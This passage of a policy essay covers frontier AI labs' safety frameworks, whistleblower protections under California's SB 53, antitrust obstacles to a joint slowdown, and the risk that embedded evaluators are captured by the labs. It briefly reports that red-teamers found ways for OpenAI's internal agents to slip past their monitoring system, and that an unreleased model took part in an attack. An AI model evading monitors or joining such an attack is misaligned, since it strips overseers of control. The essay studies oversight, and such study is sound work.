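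| OpenAI | San Francisco | December 2023 (trial version) | 3 | Many former colleagues at Anthropic; the Bletchley summit a month earlier |
| Google DeepMind | London | May 2024 | 8 | Leike had left for OpenAI in 2021; published four days before the Seoul commitments |
| Meta | Menlo Park | February 2025 | 17 | Seoul deadline |
| Microsoft | Redmond | February 2025 | 17 | Hired a DeepMind co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, in 2024; Seoul deadline |
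| xAI | Bay Area | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 and 23 | Founders came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft; Seoul deadline |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Hangzhou and Beijing | None known | – | Did not sign the Seoul commitments |

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs within about a week of one another, just before or during the Paris summit. Staff moves are unlikely to have brought the norm to all three companies in the same week.

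Mistral and the Beijing lab Zhipu also signed in Seoul, but neither appears to have published a framework by the deadline. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published one in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. DeepSeek and Alibaba made a less detailed commitment in December 2024, when they joined a Chinese industry pledge on safety.

If proximity made a large difference, the other Bay Area labs should have followed Anthropic sooner than labs elsewhere. OpenAI, Meta and xAI took 3, 17 and 17 months, averaging about 12. Google DeepMind and Microsoft took 8 and 17 months, also averaging about 12. Counting xAI's final version instead of its draft raises the Bay Area average to 14. These dates show no sign of a local effect, though five labs are far too few to rule one out.

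### Was nearness necessary, or enough?

A lab did not have to be in the Bay Area to adopt a safety framework. Google DeepMind's researchers in London could read the frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the company said its own drew on the wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling", a term the British government had used in guidance before the Bletchley summit. DeepMind also had many people who already worried about advanced AI. Some of them later moved to California, so part of the concern may have originally spread from London to San Francisco. DeepMind still had ties to the Bay Area cluster, though, through colleagues at Google in California.

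xAI shows that being in the Bay Area wasn't enough. It had founders from several careful labs, offices near OpenAI and Anthropic, and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks of San Francisco as an adviser. It still took three months longer than it had promised to replace its draft framework. xAI is only one company, and Elon Musk's control of it may have mattered more than its neighbors. But Meta is also in the Bay Area and published no earlier than Microsoft did.

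Published frameworks are a poor test of whether safety norms spread locally because anyone can download them. Unpublished practices, such as how long a lab tests a model or who can stop a training run, would be a better test because outsiders would have to learn them from people who know them.

| What to compare | Pattern if norms spread locally | Pattern if labs respond to shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
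| Timing | A lab adopts a practice soon after hiring from one that has it | Several labs adopt it together after an incident or before a deadline |
| Unpublished practices | They reach neighboring labs first | They reach few labs, or appear everywhere after the same incident |
| Branch offices | Google's California teams adopt a Bay Area practice before its London teams | All of Google's offices adopt it together |

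Researchers can reconstruct many job changes from public profiles, but labs rarely reveal when an internal practice began. California could collect those dates along with the risk summaries it already receives. Without them, when a lab hires someone and announces a new policy in the same month, researchers can't rule out that both were responses to the same scandal.

The events of September 2026 fit the view that labs adopt similar safety norms because they face the same pressures. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on September 12, which is too little time for staff changes to have spread the position between them. Dario Amodei had published a plan for slowing down that month, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators (Constantin,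 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) bases the plan on the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. Both were problems for every leading lab, wherever it was based.

### What the frameworks require now

California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so having one is no longer much evidence of a lab's norms, though the frameworks still differ in content.

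OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before the release of models with "High" abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement. Models with "Critical" abilities also need safeguards during development. OpenAI may relax these requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a spokesperson said OpenAI has since adopted further safety requirements that could slow its releases.

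Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case review before the public release of a model that has reached a critical level of ability, and it requires similar reviews for some large internal deployments. Under their 2025 frameworks, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it couldn't reduce a critical risk, and Microsoft promised to pause in similar circumstances. xAI relied more on test scores. Its August 2025 framework set a limit of less than 50% dishonest answers on a test of honesty under pressure.

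Anthropic used to have one of the strictest rules, a 2023 promise to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It withdrew that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) places the pledge in the company's "charter", but it was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic can change far more easily than a charter. Its science chief, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy also requires it to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safety work.

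Anthropic's reversal on its pause commitment counts against the idea of a race to the top. Rivals copied the practice of writing a safety framework, but none made a pause commitment strong enough for Anthropic to feel safe keeping its own. SB 53 did not stop the change, because it lets labs weaken their frameworks. Competition seems to spread norms more easily when they demand little of labs.

The same limit appears in Anthropic's share prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does. He also concludes that its main business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, the kind of progress that Amodei wants to slow.

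### The price of speaking out

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to Vox. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and said the shares at risk were about 85% of his family's wealth.

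In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI made people who chose exit give up their voice. Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within a week of the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They asked companies to end non-disparagement terms that cover safety, to create an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal.

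By 2026, staff were speaking much more openly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July with 1,171 signatures, asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research across the industry. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and is now at Thinking Machines, signed to create "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Researchers at different labs may favor slowing down without knowing that the others do, and they can find out from a public list of signatories.

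Such a list can partly replace conversations between friends, and people in London can read it as soon as people in San Francisco. The 20 most prominently displayed signers include eight people from Anthropic, four from Google, four from OpenAI (counting its foundation) and three from Meta, but none from xAI. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, so it is not simply a protest by junior staff.

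On September 7, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". His account suggests that concern can be widespread in a lab without changing its main decisions. However, it is one person's opinion of two large companies, given to explain why he quit.

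Two senior colleagues who stayed then supported parts of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Coxon's departure therefore prompted others to speak up, which Hirschman's simplest account would not predict. It helped that colleagues could agree with him publicly and apparently keep their jobs.

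Mills reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several frontier lab employees said executives did not appreciate how severe the risks were. Outsiders cannot tell what share of the staff agrees, but the number of sources makes it unlikely that only a few unhappy people held these views.

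Some of them were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. If that became a norm, customers would be safer from those models, but most governments would lose power over them, because few regulate internal use as California does. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, since a model that customers had never used took part in it.

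### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

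Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a company punishes an employee for reporting, the employee can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

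According to Winshell, critics objected that late amendments had excluded many people who might see a danger. The definition probably leaves out engineers who train models but have no safety duties. It also leaves out contractors, whom an earlier draft covered. Coxon might not have qualified, since he worked on training methods. The law would not have protected his social media post in any case, because it does not cover statements to the public or the press.

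An older California law narrows this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or a supervisor. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, so a training engineer who reports such a breach should be protected under the older law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no rule has much less protection. The 2024 letter described this problem, and a vague framework makes it worse.

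Location also matters because the labs' staff in other states may have to rely on weaker laws. DeepMind's London staff may have better protection than many San Francisco engineers. British whistleblowing law covers workers generally, not just safety staff, and protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger even if nobody has broken a law. It can also protect disclosures to the press under strict conditions.

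### Permission to slow down together

Amodei's September plan asked labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. The obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals can usually agree on how to test models, but an agreement to delay better models looks more like a cartel, because customers get a worse product than they would under competition.

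Labs may not be able to defend a joint slowdown by arguing that it is necessary for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful.

Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-month delay cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each. Their losses would total $120 million, and the labs would owe $360 million. That is 360 times the largest fine for a violation of SB 53, California's AI safety law, so agreeing with other labs to delay for safety could cost a lab far more than breaking that law.

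By September 21, plaintiffs had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (under its newer name, SpaceXAI) for allegedly making an illegal agreement to slow down, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). US courts require more than similar behavior to prove an agreement. A lab may adopt a rival's policy to avoid losing staff, or because both are responding to the same accident. The four labs' endorsements within nine hours could therefore be legal, though the plaintiffs can cite Altman's promise to match Anthropic. Executives who live in the same city have more chances to make a secret deal, but that doesn't prove they made one.

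AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Three days after the labs' endorsements, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) made a similar charge in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request a "ruse".

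A slowdown alone would be an odd way for leading labs to keep out competitors, since it would give smaller labs time to catch up. Suspicion is still reasonable, because the leaders would gain more if new rules also held back smaller labs, or if the agreement let them spend less on research without losing their lead. An exemption could reduce these risks by covering only specified safety measures, expiring after a fixed time and requiring the labs to give the government records of their talks.

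Congress had considered a narrower measure earlier in 2026. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, but no exemption appears to have become law by early December.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The Chamber is a business lobby and quoted only a small, unnamed group, but a review letter is practical because it needs no new law.

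A letter of approval from the Justice Department would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. California's attorney general could still use the state's own antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, against the labs. Even an exemption passed by Congress would leave that risk unless it also displaced state law.

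## Are overseers helped or compromised by working close to the labs?

Some of the outsiders with the deepest access to frontier labs work for small nonprofits in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco. Being nearby can help them get into the buildings, hire experts and hear about problems early. It could also lead to regulatory capture, where an overseer comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of those it oversees.

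### Who checks the labs, and from where?

| Overseer | Where it works | How it gets information |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | Berkeley | Agreements with labs |
| Transluce and Goodfire | Bay Area | Agreements with labs |
| Apollo Research | Founded in London | Agreements with labs |
| University groups | Berkeley and Stanford, among others | Mostly published material |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (federal) | Part of an agency based in Gaithersburg, Maryland | Voluntary agreements with labs |
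| UK AI Security Institute | London, with a San Francisco office announced in 2024 | Voluntary agreements with labs |
| Cal OES | Mather, near Sacramento | Reports required by SB 53 |
| California attorney general | Sacramento, with an office in San Francisco | Subpoenas and lawsuits |
| European Commission's AI Office | Brussels | Legal demands |

Most groups near the labs depend on the labs' permission, while most officials who can demand information work farther away. Cal OES is about 90 miles from OpenAI's headquarters. The main exception is the attorney general, whose lawyers work a short walk from several AI companies.

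The UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced a San Francisco office when the institute had just over 30 technical staff. One aim was to build ties with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. It is unclear how much the institute still does there. Built In's recruitment page *AI Security Institute* shows only London posts, but it lists just a few vacancies.

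### What working nearby provides

Some evidence from finance suggests that distance affects oversight. Simi Kedia and Shiva Rajgopal (2011) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was more likely to investigate companies near its offices, and that those companies were less likely to misstate their accounts. Investigators with a limited budget can visit a nearby company more cheaply, and its managers may know this. But companies in different cities differ in other ways, which could explain part of the result.

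Much of the best evidence at AI labs is available only on site. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehavior by its internal AI agents. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that the two testers had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that the testers used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises" and had an escort on site.

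The evaluators found several ways for agents to avoid monitoring and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

In November, OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). OpenAI's permission mattered far more than where the evaluators lived, since someone who lives elsewhere can stay in a hotel for a three-week visit.

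Living nearby helps more when the work is short and hard to plan. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. People who live across the bay can accept such an invitation without much trouble, while a team from Brussels might have had to choose between a long stay and several transatlantic flights.

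The Bay Area also has people who can do this work, though not many. David Rein, the METR researcher in the OpenAI exercise, had already spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring, according to METR (2026). Someone who has seen both systems may recognize a weakness at one lab that the other has fixed. But with so few people, one evaluator's blind spot could affect the oversight of two companies. Later, in October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, which raised questions about independent oversight and transparency, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

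### Can evaluators hear informal warnings?

An engineer who would never write to a regulator might mention a worry to an evaluator over lunch, but the terms of OpenAI's program for outside assessors make this harder. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups in the program seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

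*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. On this point, an assessor working inside the lab has less freedom than a journalist in another city, who can publish what an anonymous source says.

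Employees also have reasons to be careful. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by early October, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, who had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026). *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three disputed their dismissals and warned of a "chilling" effect on colleagues. Outsiders can't tell which side is right without seeing what the researchers shared, but either way, other employees may now hesitate to talk to an evaluator.

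### Two theories of capture

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the government designs and runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. Companies want favors that only a government can grant, such as subsidies or barriers against new competitors, and politicians want votes and money. A small industry with a lot at stake can organize easily, while each member of the public loses too little to fight the regulation.

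Stigler tested this on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railroads carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

On Stigler's account, a lab's influence depends on what it can offer. It can donate to a politician or hire an official in Washington as easily as in San Francisco. Location matters mainly because the lab's employees vote and pay taxes where they live. Stigler's theory also predicts rules that hurt small competitors. SB 53 doesn't fit this well, since its main duties apply only to large developers. But the removal of its audits fits the theory's broader claim that industries shape regulation in their own favor.

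In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) argues that self-interest cannot fully explain why American officials loosened bank rules before the 2008 financial crisis, since many of them could sincerely have believed that this served the public. He writes that officials also tend to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, of people with higher status, and of people in their social circle. In one experiment he cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random.

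Kwak also describes how staff from a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank in 2010. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, but the person actually worked for one of the bank's other regulators, which kept a team on site.

If Kwak is right, closeness is a danger even when nobody offers an evaluator a job. Six people who spend four months working beside OpenAI's researchers could come to trust them more than the evidence justifies. The researchers' status could have a similar effect, because they work with models that few outsiders have used.

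AI differs from banking in that some senior lab employees say their industry might kill everyone, while few bank employees thought this about theirs in 2007. Many evaluators chose the job because they share that fear, much as people who care about pollution tend to join the Environmental Protection Agency, an agency Kwak contrasts with the bank regulators. Friends at a lab are therefore unlikely to convince them that advanced AI is harmless. They may be more likely to accept another view common in the labs, that someone will build dangerous AI anyway and the most careful company should do it first. An evaluator who believed this might report every flaw honestly and still never recommend that a lab stop.

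METR and Redwood have published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence against capture. But readers can't see what evaluators decided not to look for. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that cultural capture is hard to prove because officials' decisions always have several possible causes. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, found the same difficulty in finance. Financial regulators need frequent contact with companies because the companies have the information, so it is hard to say objectively whether a close relationship is essential or corrupting.

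### Jobs, money and personal ties

The Carnegie guide to laws like SB 53, by Ziosi and colleagues, shows how quickly people in this field move to AI labs, government and funders. It lists 13 writers and five advisers. By the time it came out in November 2026, one writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had joined Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, had joined OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, had joined Cal OES, which receives incident reports from both companies. Two more had joined Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work.

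Two of the 18, or 11%, had gone to labs. This does not show that the guide favored the labs, and the guide calls for California to get more information from them. It would be more worrying if either man had been negotiating for a job while he worked on the text, but the disclosures don't show when the talks began. Chen's move could strengthen oversight, since Cal OES gained someone who has studied the law it helps carry out.

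There is better evidence on such moves in finance, where there have been more of them. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) found that financial companies' shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day the companies announced the hiring of a former regulator. Investors apparently thought these hires were valuable, which could be because of their expertise or their influence over former colleagues. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more bank regulators left for private companies when enforcement was strict. That suggests banks often wanted people who understood tough rules, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators earned their jobs by being lenient.

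The firings at OpenAI also suggest that overseers who join a lab don't always take its side. Korbak had worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research before they joined OpenAI, and whatever the merits of their dismissals, neither seems to have adopted management's view of the company.

Because leading labs pay more, government agencies can expect to lose some of the experts they train. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while the labs advertise research jobs at well above that and add shares.

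Nonprofits have funding ties as well. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Redwood Research more than $20 million between 2021 and 2023. Coefficient Giving's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. A reader of a Redwood report on Anthropic should know about these ties, though they don't show that Redwood treats Anthropic leniently.

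Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has a more direct commercial tie to OpenAI, which it is assessing. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the lab for access. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will accept no payment, though OpenAI will provide computing, equipment and desks for the six-week project. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for confidential details to be removed from the report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its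 full findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. An evaluator that displeases a lab might not be invited back, and would then have much less to report.

### Which remedies might work?

A cooling-off period makes an overseer wait before joining a company they have overseen. US law bars a senior examiner of a large bank from working for that bank until a year after leaving the regulator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists cooling-off periods among its rules.

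Such a wait reduces the temptation to please a future employer but does not remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector could earn an extra $400,000 a year at a lab for the next five years, or $2 million in total. A one-year wait at the old salary would cut the gain to $1.6 million, leaving 80% of the incentive. A much longer wait might discourage experts from becoming inspectors.

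California's ban on non-compete clauses would probably stop a Berkeley nonprofit from enforcing a contract that barred its staff from joining a lab. Legislators could solve this by requiring a cooling-off period for evaluators.

Disclosure is an easier remedy. The Carnegie guide disclosed where its writers had gone, and Transluce plans to publish which of its requests OpenAI refused. AB 1405 will set independence and reporting standards for AI auditors from 2029, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Disclosure lets readers discount a report by an evaluator with close ties to a lab, but they still won't know what an independent evaluator would have found.

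The evidence is stronger for not letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants also cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the central fund.

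A fee paid by the labs can still work if they can't choose who receives it. Kwak describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator funded by fees, seemed to attract banks by promising lax supervision. New York's charge on large AI developers avoids this problem because a developer can't pick another state's office. SB 813 is more exposed to it because labs can choose among the verification organizations that California recognizes, or use none. The Governor of California has endorsed the November report's proposal for mandatory outside checks. If the state adopted that proposal, it could assign verifiers itself. That would also make evaluators less dependent on a lab's goodwill for access.

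Rotating inspectors addresses the friendships that worried Kwak. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually keeps at least two inspectors at each nuclear power site and moves them after at most seven years. Seven years could be too long for AI labs. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had teams inside large banks, and one said capture had set in within three weeks. That is one person's impression, and frequent rotation would be hard in AI oversight because so few people can do the work. A lab might also spend weeks explaining its systems to each new inspector.

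Another option is to leave inspectors at the lab but have officials in another city decide how to act on their findings. The nuclear industry shows the limits of this idea. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors based at the plant had missed it. The previous autumn, officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's headquarters in Maryland had considered ordering an early shutdown for an inspection, but let the plant run until February. The commission's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to limit the owner's costs. California could have officials in Sacramento review inspectors' reports from San Francisco. This would reduce the influence of friendships at the labs, but the officials could still be influenced by the state's interest in the taxes that the labs'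 employees pay.
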